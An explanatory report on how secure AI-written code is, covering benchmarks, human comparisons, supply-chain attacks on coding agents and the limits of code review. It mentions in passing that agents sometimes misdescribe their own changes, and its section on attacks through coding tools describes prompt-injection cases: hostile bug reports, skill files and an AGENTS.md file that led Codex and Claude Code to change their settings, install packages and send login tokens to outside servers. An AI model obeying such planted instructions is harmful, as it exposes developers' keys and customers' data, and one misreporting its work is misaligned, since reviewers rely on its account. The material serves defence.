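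The ranking of the models depends on whether remembered repairs count. According to *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026), Opus 5 would lead with a secure pass rate of 46.4% if they counted, ahead of Fable 5.1 with 41.3%. Without them, Fable 5.1 leads with 37.4%, ahead of Opus 5 with 32.4%. The lower figures are the better guide for the heating company because its private code has no published repair for a model to remember, although a remembered repair would keep a customer just as safe as a newly reasoned one.

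*Last Secure Code Benchmark* reports similar results for a wider range of code, with tasks in seven programming languages. Its six agents had functional pass rates between 73.6% and 91.3%. The best agent, which used Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both functional and secure for 25.1% of the tasks. Given the range of functional pass rates, this implies that between 66% and 73% of its working solutions were insecure.

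The improvement on Endor Labs' leaderboard seems to conflict with Veracode's flat 56%, partly because Veracode averages over a large number of models, many of them small, which hides progress among the best models. But Veracode's best scores have not risen either: its spring update put GPT-5 models with extended reasoning at 70–72%, slightly above GPT-5.5's later 68%. Unlike models in Veracode's test, agents in a real project can read the surrounding code and the existing protections. Newer models may have improved mostly at using that information, though neither test can confirm this.

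### Why the published rates differ so widely

Most researchers who test the security of generated code choose tasks in which a particular flaw is possible, since a request to sort a list would reveal little about security. Their rates therefore apply to security-sensitive code, not to everything a model writes. In the best-known early test, in 2021, Pearce and colleagues had GitHub Copilot, then a new coding assistant, complete 89 scenarios based on MITRE's list of the most dangerous weaknesses. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, a summary of a later study, argues that such results were probably too high because the prompts often included partly written code that was already vulnerable.

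A prompt can also describe the flaw in plain English. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) used 81 prompts that earlier researchers had designed to bring out specific weaknesses. One asks for a function that takes a name from the web address and "opens the file images/name". Code that follows this literally is open to path traversal. Gemini wrote such code, while IBM's watsonx used a library function that blocks the attack. But the prompt had described the insecure method, and a junior developer given the same sentence might have written the same code as Gemini.

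The choice of detector can change the result even more. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, collected 3,500 pieces of code from seven models, which did not include the strongest ones available. Their own tool, COBALT, flagged 55.8% of them. COBALT looks for suspicious patterns and, where it can, translates the danger into a formula for Z3, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. A typical finding in the C language is this line, which reserves memory for n numbers:

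```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

Each number takes up 4 bytes, so the program multiplies n by 4 to calculate how much memory to reserve. In 32-bit arithmetic, results wrap around to zero at 2³². If n is 2³⁰ + 1, the product is 2³² + 4, which the computer stores as 4. The program then reserves 4 bytes for more than a billion numbers and writes past the end of that space. Z3 can find this value of n automatically, and it produced such values for 1,055 findings.

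This proves that a dangerous n exists, but not that anybody could get that n into the program, because COBALT lets n take any value, even if the surrounding code restricts it. Blain and Noiseux tested seven of their findings and confirmed six, but they chose the seven themselves.

On a smaller set of 250 pieces of code, COBALT flagged 64.8%, while two common scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, together flagged 7.6%, so the reported rate of insecure code depends heavily on the tool. The common scanners probably miss real flaws, since they and four other established tools caught only 2 of the 90 problems for which Z3 had found a value. But some of the difference comes from what COBALT counts as a vulnerability, and Blain and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI, so they have an interest in COBALT finding more than other tools.

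Much of the gap between 2% and 91% comes from the unit being counted. If each snippet independently has a 2% chance of containing a vulnerability, an application made of 100 snippets has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of containing at least one. The same effect appears within *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, which tests each of its 150 scenarios at the scale of a function, a file and a large part of a codebase. The best model passed 25.1% of the individual tasks but passed 12% of the scenarios at all three sizes.

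Benchmarks also differ in whether the model may test its work. In Veracode's benchmark, the model only completes a function, whereas the agents in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* had up to 500 turns and could build and run the project. Functional tests rarely reveal security flaws, so testing can increase the number of working solutions without increasing the number of secure ones, which raises the insecure share of working code. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* found that taking more turns did not make the code more secure.

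Extra work can help if the model directs it at the right problem. In one of Endor Labs' tasks, taken from the home-automation software Home Assistant, the original programmers had let anyone on the network read an error log without logging in. According to Compagna, Fable 5.1 read the login code and the file-serving code before editing anything, worked out that files served this way bypass the login check, and wrote a page that requires a login. The heating company's agent needed to work out something similar about who owns a home.

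### Compared with code that people write

None of the benchmark scores so far shows that models write less secure code than people do. Every SusVibes task comes from a feature that a programmer first wrote insecurely, so the secure pass rate of those first human attempts is zero. Fable 5.1 scored 37.4% on Endor Labs' version, but the comparison is unfair to people because Zhao and colleagues picked tasks on which people had failed. The benchmark leaves out the many similar features that programmers wrote safely elsewhere.

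A better comparison gives people and models the same tasks, without choosing tasks because people had failed at them. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) took functions that people had written for open-source projects and asked three families of models to write each one from its description. They ran Semgrep on all versions of 787,562 functions. The table shows the share of functions with at least one security finding.

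| Language | People | OpenAI GPT | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

In Python and Java, all the models did worse than people, though Qwen was almost level in Python. In C, the totals are close, but the models' code had fewer findings in the two highest severity levels. Each model's code had between 5,941 and 11,491, while the human code had 13,565, mainly memory-safety mistakes.

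This comparison is biased in both directions. The human functions came from existing projects, where people may have reviewed and repaired them over the years, while the models had one attempt and saw only a description. But the generated functions were about half as long, partly because they left out error handling and unusual cases, so there were fewer places for a flaw. Qwen's low figure for C is partly misleading, because about 16% of its C output was empty or malformed and Semgrep could not check it for flaws. The models are also older. Improta and colleagues tested the newer Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks and got security findings on about a third of them, but they took these tasks from a set of especially problematic functions, so the result cannot be compared with the human rates in the table.

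*Can AI find and repair insecure code?* reaches a milder conclusion, that generated code is about as likely to contain vulnerabilities as code written by developers. The researchers ran several scanners on 2,315 generated snippets in C, C++ and C# that developers had requested in ordinary work. They checked the warnings by hand and confirmed 56 vulnerabilities in 48 files, about 2% of the total.

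The requests in that study are more realistic than benchmark prompts, but the 2% is probably too low for finished software. Many snippets were incomplete, and the researchers did not have the surrounding projects. A missing ownership check, for example, would be hard to recognise because the check might be elsewhere in the project. The languages may matter too, since Improta and colleagues also found the smallest overall difference in C.

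Earlier studies are just as divided. As Morkonda and colleagues summarise them, Asare and colleagues found that models were about as secure as human developers, with small differences between types of weakness. Perry and colleagues found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, while Sandoval and colleagues found no significant difference. Perry's study had 47 participants and five short tasks, and Sandoval's tasks involved low-level C. Both studies tested people using early assistants, so they don't measure how secure code is when an agent writes the whole change.

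The evidence therefore supports the fairly weak claim that some models have written less secure Python and Java than people, with no clear overall difference in C. There seems to be no fair comparison between the strongest current agents and professional programmers. Such a comparison would give both the same description, codebase and hidden security tests, along with similar tools, on tasks that nobody had chosen because one side had failed at them. It would count insecure features rather than findings per line, because people and models write at different lengths. It would also compare code at the same stage. Many published comparisons put a model's first draft beside human code that had already been reviewed, but a company that reviews its agents' work needs to know what flaws remain after both have been reviewed.

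Even if a test found that an agent's changes are insecure exactly as often as a programmer's, a company that merges five times as many changes after adopting the agent would ship five times as many insecure ones, unless its reviewers catch a larger share.

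## Attacks that enter through the coding tools

The stranger who switched off the family's heating attacked a finished product. An attacker can also target a product while it is being written, through the text and software that a coding agent takes in. The agent may then bring malicious code into the product or expose the keys to the company's servers while doing exactly what its vendor intended, such as installing a package or following a project's instructions.

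### Packages that a model invents

Most programs depend on packages, which are code that other people have published. Developers download them from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, with a command that names the package. Language models sometimes write this command for a package that does not exist. Usually the installation fails and somebody corrects the name. But an attacker who notices that models keep inventing the same name can register it and publish malicious code under it. This attack is usually called slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

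Suppose the heating company's agent makes up the name of a package for converting temperatures, and an attacker has published a package under that name. The attacker's code can run on the developer's laptop as soon as the agent installs the package, and it also reaches customers if the package stays in the app. The company can best stop the attack before installation, by checking the package's history or allowing only approved packages. A reviewer who notices the strange name in the pull request can keep the package out of the release, but by then the code has already run on the laptop.

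Spracklen and colleagues published the original study of the problem in 2025. They had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 write 576,000 pieces of code in answer to programming questions, some from the forum Stack Overflow and some written by a language model. They then checked whether the packages in the code existed. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models, which anyone can download. In total, the models invented 205,474 different names. An attacker needs names that recur, and according to TechRadar's *"Slopsquatting" attacks are using AI-hallucinated names resembling popular libraries to spread malware*, 58% of invented names did so within ten runs.

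In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and later checked the package names against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented, so the newer models were about as reliable as the commercial models of 2024. The open model in the test, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer an outlier. These rates are about a fifth lower than in earlier versions of the paper, mainly because Churilov had counted some correct Python code as wrong when the name used to import a package differed from the name used to install it.

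Small models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, at least some of them very small, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. A company that runs a small model on its own computers to keep its code private may therefore face more of this risk.

All five models that Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registers one could reach users of several tool vendors at once. Churilov notes that registering a name takes only an email address, and that PyPI and npm do not check a newcomer's packages before publishing them. Even so, registrations seem to be rare. Of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov followed, 25 had been registered about six months later. The list of shared names had been public by accident for most of that time, and names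 on it were registered no more often than the others, though the sample was too small to detect anything but a large effect.

If the models suggest the registered names as often as the rest, about one package mention in 2,000 would lead to a newly registered package. At least one of the 25 contained malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or defenders, who also reserve names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

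The evidence for successful attacks is thinner. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, noticed that AI tools were recommending react-codeshift, a blend of two real package names. Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Evolution* (2026) traces the name to a set of AI-written skill files, which give an agent instructions for a particular kind of task. No person had reviewed the files, and copies had spread to 237 code repositories. Eriksen registered the name before an attacker could. DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack* dates the spread to after he registered it, but both accounts describe agents trying to install the package.

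A malicious package called unused-imports was still getting 233 downloads a week in early February. The real package is eslint-plugin-unused-imports. Aikido thinks attackers are already using package names invented by AI models but concedes that it cannot prove what they intended. Some of the downloads may have come from people who did not get the name from a model. Kovacs (2026), in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*, reports that researchers demonstrated the weakness in a test, using invented names to run their own code through popular AI assistants.

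Attackers used similar tricks on people long before this. In typosquatting, they register a misspelling of a popular package's name and wait for somebody to type it. In dependency confusion, which the researcher Birsan disclosed in 2021, they publish a package with the same name as one a company uses internally, and the company's installer may fetch the public one.

Language models can repeat the same mistake to many developers in similar words, and an agent can install the package without anybody looking at it. Checking that the package exists does not solve the problem. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) looked for invented names in the output of locally run models, and half of the names they flagged already belonged to low-quality lookalikes on PyPI. Passing tests are also weaker evidence than they used to be. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) explains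 that a developer normally installs the documented packages and then runs the tests, whereas an agent chooses the commands itself.

### Instructions hidden in files and issue reports

A coding agent's context mixes the user's request with the contents of files, so the agent cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from those an outsider has written into a file. Security researchers use the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks that exploit this weakness.

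At the heating company, a stranger could report a bug in the temperature screen and include instructions for coding agents in the report. When the developer asks the agent to fix the bug, it reads the whole report and may follow those instructions too. It might remove a security check, which a reviewer could see in the pull request. It might also install a package or send a key to an outside server, which may leave no trace in the pull request. The company can reduce the danger by controlling whose text the agent reads, requiring approval for risky commands, limiting the agent's permissions and isolating it from valuable systems.

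*A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) describes a hostile AGENTS.md file that the security company Forever Security found on a customer's computer in 2026. Developers use AGENTS.md files to keep standing instructions for coding agents, and this one looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. It contained instructions for OpenAI's agent Codex to change its settings, connect to a tool that the attacker had chosen and install a malicious npm package. Forever's own product blocked the package before installation. The researchers did not know how the file had got into the customer's Downloads folder, but noted that a website can put a file there without a click.

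In isolated tests, mostly with a harmless program in place of the malicious one, Codex ran the program in more than 90% of attempts. The researchers also wrote a similar file for Claude Code, which followed it and altered its own settings roughly half the time. The new settings sent its connection, including the user's login token, to the researchers' server. Codex follows such a file only in a trusted folder, but Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. Forever argued that the vendors had nothing to patch, because agents are meant to trust the folder they work in and browsers are meant to save files. If so, an update may not remove the problem.

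Skill files can carry attacks in the same way. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) describes how malicious skills can steer an agent towards packages the attacker has chosen, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for the model to invent a package name. Criminals have cloned existing skills and later added code that steals passwords and keys, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. One family of these skills reached 1.7 million downloads, but that is not a count of victims, since some people may have downloaded a copy before the malicious code was added.

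Researchers have also found technical flaws in the tools themselves that make such attacks easier. *CVE-2026-31854 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes one in versions of the code editor Cursor before 2.0. Instructions on a website could make Cursor run commands if the attacker also bypassed its list of permitted commands. Rapid7 describes another, in versions before 3.0.0, that let a project's settings file run commands without the user's approval. Cursor has fixed both.

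*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw that affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. These agents requested a specific, reviewed version of a plugin but never checked that they had received that version. The flaw has been demonstrated, but a company could have used any of these tools without being attacked.

The Miasma worm, a malicious program that spreads itself, was a real attack. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* found that it had planted itself in configuration files for seven tools. These files can start a program when a developer opens a folder or installs packages. Three of the tools were Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor. The other four, including npm and the code editor VS Code, are ordinary programming tools, so the risk from such files is older than coding agents.

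With coding agents, ordinary prose can now have the same effect as a program. Anyone who can file a bug report can write a hostile one, but it used to work only if a person believed it and acted on it. Now an agent that reads the report can carry out the instructions in it.

### Passwords and keys in generated code

Programs often need a password or key to use another service, such as a database. Developers should store it separately, but writing it directly into the code is quicker and works just as well in a test. An attacker can then find the key by searching public code or taking apart a downloaded app, without having to influence the agent. If the heating company's agent wrote the database key into the phone app, the key might open the records of every home, so the stranger would not need to try one home number after another. A scanner can catch such a key before the developer commits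 the code. Once the code is published, the company has to cancel the key, because deleting the line leaves a copy in the project's history.

The security company GitGuardian searches public commits on GitHub for these leaks. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new leaks in 2025, 34% more than the year before. It gives a leak rate of 3.2% for commits written with Claude Code, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. GitGuardian describes these rates as shares of commits, but the 1.5% equals the number of leaked keys divided by the number of commits (28.65 million ÷ 1.94 billion). The rates are therefore probably leaked keys per hundred commits, and one commit can leak several keys.

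GitGuardian identified Claude Code's commits by the "Co-Authored" line in the commit message. Developers can delete that line, so some of the agent's code probably ended up in the comparison group. From April onwards, commits written with Claude Code also had about twice as many lines on average as the others, so the leak rate per line may have been much the same. The comparison also can't separate the agent's effect on leaks from that of its users, many of whom may have been new to programming.

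Claude Code's commits leaked 31 keys per thousand in August but 13 per thousand in December, the same rate as commits by people alone. The yearly average is therefore a poor guide to current agents. GitGuardian connects the fall with the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, but the rate had already begun to fall after August. GitGuardian also sells software for finding leaked keys, so it benefits if the problem looks serious.

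People leaked keys long before agents did. GitGuardian found 11 million newly leaked keys in 2021, and more than 64% of the keys it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. Agents increase the amount of code in which a key can appear. They also create new places for keys, such as the configuration files that connect agents to outside tools. GitGuardian found more than 24,000 keys in those files.

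Malicious packages can also steal keys from developers' machines. In an attack called Shai-Hulud 2, infected npm packages searched each computer for keys during installation. GitGuardian examined the results from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different keys, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Most of the machines were automated build servers, which test and assemble software for whole teams. A coding agent that installs an infected package exposes the same kinds of keys, although this attack did not depend on agents.

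### A tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace

Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes how an attacker used leaked keys to reach users of its coding tool in October 2026. Cursor had shared records of agents' sessions with Fireworks, a supplier that trained and ran models for it. Fireworks exposed the key to these records, and the attacker used it to copy them. Most were from 2025, and a few still contained passwords or keys. The attacker used these to get into several online services that Cursor used and found another key, which gave access to the store from which Cursor delivers its editor's extensions.

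On October 29 the attacker put tampered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension into that store. They stayed there for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 people received one. Anthropic had not published the copies, and the attack did not rely on a flaw in its product. According to Cursor's *Security notice* from the same day, the tampered extension sent the attacker details such as the user's name and network address, then tried to give the attacker lasting access to the computer. This failed on most machines because the extension lacked administrator rights, but the extension could still leave the attacker's login key behind. Cursor warned that uninstalling the extension might not be enough.

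This attack did affect customers. The attacker installed the extension on some of their computers and obtained some customer support data and emails, as well as keys to other services belonging to fewer than 0.01% of customers. Cursor reports that the attacker did not reach its customers' code repositories, so this is not a known case of malicious code passing through a coding tool into someone else's product.

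Attackers have often hidden malicious code in updates to trusted software, and the same method could have worked with a spelling checker. The agents mattered earlier in the attack because their session records contained keys, and Cursor had kept those records and sent them to a supplier for training. A company that ships software and scans only its code for keys would miss those in its agents' records.

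### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also try to influence a model before anyone uses it, by publishing code or text that a model developer will collect for training. The agent would then write insecure code without reading anything hostile during its work, because it had learned the insecure pattern as normal, perhaps only for certain kinds of request. The shipping company could catch the vulnerability in review or security tests, like any other, but only the model developer can inspect the training data.

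Training data affects the code that models write, as Xia and Alalfi found when they removed vulnerable examples from it. A mistake in that data could also spread across vendors. All five models that Churilov tested invented some of the same package names. Churilov thinks that some of these names come from tutorials and posts that call a package by the wrong name, which several companies then collected as training data. This explanation is plausible, but Churilov did not test it, and it does not show how much text an attacker would have to plant.

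Attackers could also undermine training meant to stop models from inventing package names. Spracklen and other colleagues developed a method that looks up each name in the registry and trains the model to avoid names that do not exist. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, the method treats it as real, a problem the researchers call oracle poisoning. Churilov's count suggests that such opportunities are rare, since only about 1% of invented names had been registered after six months.

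There seems to be no documented case of planted training data causing a vulnerability in a commercial product. The closest real attack may be a campaign called PromptMink. *幽靈依賴* (張, 2026), an article on "ghost dependencies", attributes it to a group with links to North Korea. Since September 2025 the group has published useful packages that bring in other packages containing malware. It wrote the useful packages' documentation so that language models would recommend them. This documentation could mislead an agent during an ordinary search, so the campaign doesn't show that anybody poisoned a model's training. In the Cursor incident, the attacker copied records meant for training but could not have changed them with the stolen key, because the storage was read-only.

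The closest older counterpart is programmers' long-standing habit of copying insecure answers from forums. A programmer who copied one could return to the page and perhaps find a reply objecting to it. A model usually doesn't link to the examples behind its code, so a company that finds a flaw in that code may never learn whether someone planted it.

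## What human review catches and why it falls behind

The colleague who approved the pull request was the last person who could have stopped the heating company's faulty endpoint. They saw a short function in which every line was correct. The flaw was a missing comparison, and a pull request shows only added or deleted lines.

To find the flaw, the reviewer had to ask who may send this request and whose home it can change. The changed lines do not contain the answer, so the reviewer must either already know that a home belongs to one account or open the older endpoints to see what they check. The reviewer must then imagine a user who sends somebody else's home number. This could take several minutes for a function that looks finished.

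### Why fluent code gets less scrutiny

Messy code gives a reviewer reason to slow down. Agents' code is often tidy and arrives with passing tests, so the reviewer gets no sign from its style or test results that a check is missing. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of these, 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, 55% had difficulty with large changes or changes across several files, and only 2% said that reviewing agents' code was generally not challenging. The respondents were paid volunteers, not a representative sample.

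Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, adds to the problem. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a tool links a small change to the wrong bug report. The developer accepts the link because the accompanying description looks authoritative, and other tools then summarise the change based on the wrong purpose.

Real developers describe similar habits. One developer in the interview study *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) glances over the new functions, reads the agent's closing summary and concludes that the agent "did the right thing based on what it said". *Who Finishes the Job?* cites research that found agents occasionally misdescribe their own changes. But even an accurate summary would not have helped the heating company, because "Users can now change their home's settings" is true of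 the faulty endpoint.

### Experiments with coding assistants

The best-known evidence that people trust generated code too much comes from *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), in which Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, two thirds of them undergraduates, five short programming tasks. They gave 33 participants, chosen at random, access to an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model of the time, and the other 14 worked without one. The table shows the share of answers the researchers judged fully secure.

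| Task | With assistant | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one permitted folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number, in C | 21% | 14% |

On the database task, 36% of the people with the AI assistant wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without it. Yet on every task, the people with the assistant were on average more confident that their answer was secure. One participant said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now." Among the people with the assistant, those who trusted it least tended to do best.

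These numbers are less reliable than their fame suggests. The comparison group had only 14 people, so 7% is one person. When Perry and colleagues pooled all five tasks and adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the difference in security just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) found a much smaller effect. They had 58 students write 11 functions for a shopping list in C over two weeks. Half of the students had an assistant that suggested short pieces of code. The researchers tested whether the assisted group's rate of severe weaknesses per line was more than 10% above the other group's, and concluded that it was not. The assisted group's average was lower, and 63% of the bugs in its code were in parts the students had written themselves.

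The two studies conflict less than people often assume, because Perry's only task in C showed no clear harm either. Both studies are now dated, because the models were far weaker than current ones and participants incorporated suggestions one piece at a time.

In newer experiments, code written with assistants is no longer clearly less secure. For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had 159 developers, mostly freelancers, build a small web application with the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI. They checked the working submissions for five protections. The average was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid one, and the differences were not statistically significant.

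Results varied by type of flaw, which the averages don't show. Insecure password storage appeared in 40% of submissions written without AI and 19% of those written with it. But about 95% of submissions in both groups lacked protection against requests that another website forges in a user's name. Like an ownership check, this protection is easy to leave out because the application works without it. Programming experience did improve security, but the paper reports the effect inconsistently. An increase of one standard deviation in experience raised the odds of passing a security check by 43% in one place and 23% in another.

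People also misjudge the security of code written without AI. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, had 44 professionals complete two security tasks in Java, one with GitHub Copilot and one without. None of the solutions they analysed was fully secure. Across 88 attempts, participants described their own solution as insecure only 11 times, and using Copilot made no significant difference to how often they did so. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be ordinary overconfidence, which would also affect a reviewer reading a colleague's work.

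All these experiments tested people who were writing code with an assistant. No published experiment seems to have measured how many known flaws professionals find when they review an agent's finished pull request.

The closest evidence comes from *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of developers' real sessions with coding agents. In automated scans, vibe-coded commits added vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of commits that people wrote alone and 3.2 times the rate of commits that people and agents wrote together. The rate for joint commits was therefore only about a fifth higher than the rate for human ones. Human involvement may well have prevented many flaws, but people who accept everything an agent writes may also be less experienced and may ask for different things, which could explain some of the difference.

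### The arithmetic of more changes

Agents make review harder even if nothing about the code changes except its quantity. The number of flaws that reach customers depends on three things:

escaped flaws = changes × flaw rate × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the heating company merges 100 changes a month, 5% of them contain a vulnerability, and reviewers catch 60% of those. Five changes a month are vulnerable, and two of them reach customers. The company then adopts a coding agent and merges 300 changes a month with the same reviewers, who now have a third as much time for each.

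| Changes | Flaw rate | Detection rate | Flawed changes | Escaped flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 60% | 5 | 2 |
| 300 | 5% | 60% | 15 | 6 |
| 300 | 5% | 40% | 15 | 9 |
| 300 | 5% | 87% | 15 | 2 |
| 300 | 2.5% | 73% | 7.5 | 2 |

If the reviewers somehow stay as effective as before, six flaws escape. If the hurry reduces their detection rate to 40%, nine escape. To let only two escape, they would have to catch about 87% of the flawed changes, far more than they caught when they had three times as long to review each change. Better code would lower the detection rate they need, but only to about 73% if the agent's changes were flawed half as often as the old team's.

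The formula treats all flaws as equally easy to find. Reviewers probably catch a password written into the code more often than a missing ownership check, so flaws like the one in the heating app would make up a disproportionate share of those they miss.

The real increase in volume can be much larger than threefold. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer who went from committing a few hundred lines a week to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting agents. In Sandoval's experiment, three of the researchers spent 22 hours together auditing 63 short programs, or 66 person-hours for roughly 16,000 lines. At that pace, auditing the developer's weekly output would take roughly 40 to 80 hours. An ordinary review is quicker but less thorough, and it can miss flaws like one from the experiment. A student using the assistant submitted a function that passed the basic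 tests, but a long item name could overrun the memory set aside for it. The size of that memory was defined elsewhere in the file, so a reviewer could not judge the danger from the function alone.

In Wu's survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code.

### How agents' changes get reviewed in practice

Much of the field evidence comes from AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests on GitHub from 2025. Most have no record of a human review; *Who Finishes the Job?* cites a figure of 61.4%. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' and people's pull requests within the same projects. Among those that received any review, people alone reviewed 8% of the agents' pull requests and 25% of the human ones. AI tools did most of the reviews of agents' work.

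Duma and colleagues warn that a missing record of review does not prove that nobody looked at the code. A developer may read the change in an editor and open the pull request only as a formality. Merging code without review is also an old habit. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the average project merged 34.5% of agents' pull requests without human review, compared with 30.5% of people's. By that count, agents' pull requests are merged unreviewed only slightly more often than people's, but agents have also added a great many pull requests.

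*The Quiet Contributions* (Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) found that 69.8% of agents' pull requests to popular Python projects had no comments or discussion. Nearly all the silent ones that had been merged or closed came from OpenAI's Codex, and projects merged 95.7% of Codex's. This could reflect how people used Codex in 2025 more than how agents are used in general. A scanner found no net change in the number of vulnerabilities for 98.5% of the silent pull requests. That is mildly reassuring, but a scanner would probably have passed the heating endpoint too.

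More worryingly, *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) found that 15.4% of 675 security-related changes introduced at least one new warning from a security scanner. The paper's counts for each agent imply that warnings appeared in about 14% of merged changes and 13% of rejected ones, so reviewers kept out changes with warnings hardly any better than random selection would have. Some of the warnings are presumably false alarms, and reviewers may have caught flaws that the scanner missed. But if review were effective at keeping out security flaws, warnings should be less common in merged changes than in rejected ones.

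Acceptance rates are a poor guide to how carefully people review code. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) found that projects merged 87.4% of pull requests with undisclosed agent involvement and 78.9% of human ones, even though the typical agent change was four times as long. Within the same project, however, the agents' changes were 4 percentage points less likely to be merged than human ones. The agents' overall rate was higher because of projects that merge most of what they receive.

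The evidence on time is also mixed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that agents' pull requests are merged several times faster, with less discussion. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found faster merging, but with slightly more comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code. None of these studies measured how many minutes reviewers spent reading, and the arithmetic depends on that figure.

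Pull requests also leave out much of what an agent does along the way, such as running commands. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code often let the agent take at least one type of action, such as using the internet, without looking closely. So did 67% of other developers. Developers who had heard of security incidents or bad practices involving agents approved actions without close review more often than those who had not, perhaps because heavy users hear more stories and face more requests. But the difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Warnings may therefore do little to change what people approve.

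### Understanding and skill

A reviewer who does not understand a codebase cannot notice what is missing from it. People used to gain much of this understanding by writing the code. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent writes it instead. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

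The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on 12 questions about their own code, which they had to answer without looking at the whole program. When both groups then had to extend their programs without the agent, those who had used it earlier did only slightly better, although they had started from better code.

Active review seemed to help. Students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time scored 78% on the questions, while those who let changes through automatically scored 62%. But the groups had only seven and six people, and the first group already knew more about programming. Even that group scored below the average of the students who wrote their own code. The experiment measured understanding, not the ability to find flaws, and a professional reviewer can open the code and look things up. Still, the results give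 a reason to doubt that approving changes teaches people a codebase as well as writing it does.

Understanding one program is different from having a skill that carries over to the next. Balepur and colleagues say AI tools can also harm the learning of new skills, citing Shen and Tamkin's 2026 Anthropic experiment on learning with AI help. This matters for review because Jost's more experienced participants wrote more secure code, and several of them said they relied on their experience to check Gemini's output.

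*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* describes a possible vicious circle. When people have too much generated code to review, they review it less deeply, so they understand the codebase less and their later reviews get worse. This theory is based on practitioners' published opinions, and some practitioners held the opposite view, that reviewing AI code trains people to notice subtle bugs. Both could be true of different teams, since a reviewer who approves forty changes a day probably learns much less than one who has time to investigate each change.

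It is unclear whether companies will maintain a supply of people who can review code, and their incentives give reason for doubt. A company that lets agents do its junior developers' work saves money at once, but may not run short of experienced reviewers for years. It can also hope to hire reviewers trained elsewhere, but this works only while enough companies keep training them. There seems to be no good data yet on what companies are doing about this.

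### The case against reading every line

Some developers think companies shouldn't try to preserve line-by-line review, because it was never reliable. The evidence gives them considerable support. People shipped code without ownership checks long before agents existed, professionals in Mousavi's experiment failed to recognise flaws in code they had just written, and many projects merged human changes without any review. An automatic check runs on the three-hundredth change exactly as it did on the first. On this view, companies should put their effort into tests and other checks, and stop claiming that somebody has read every change.

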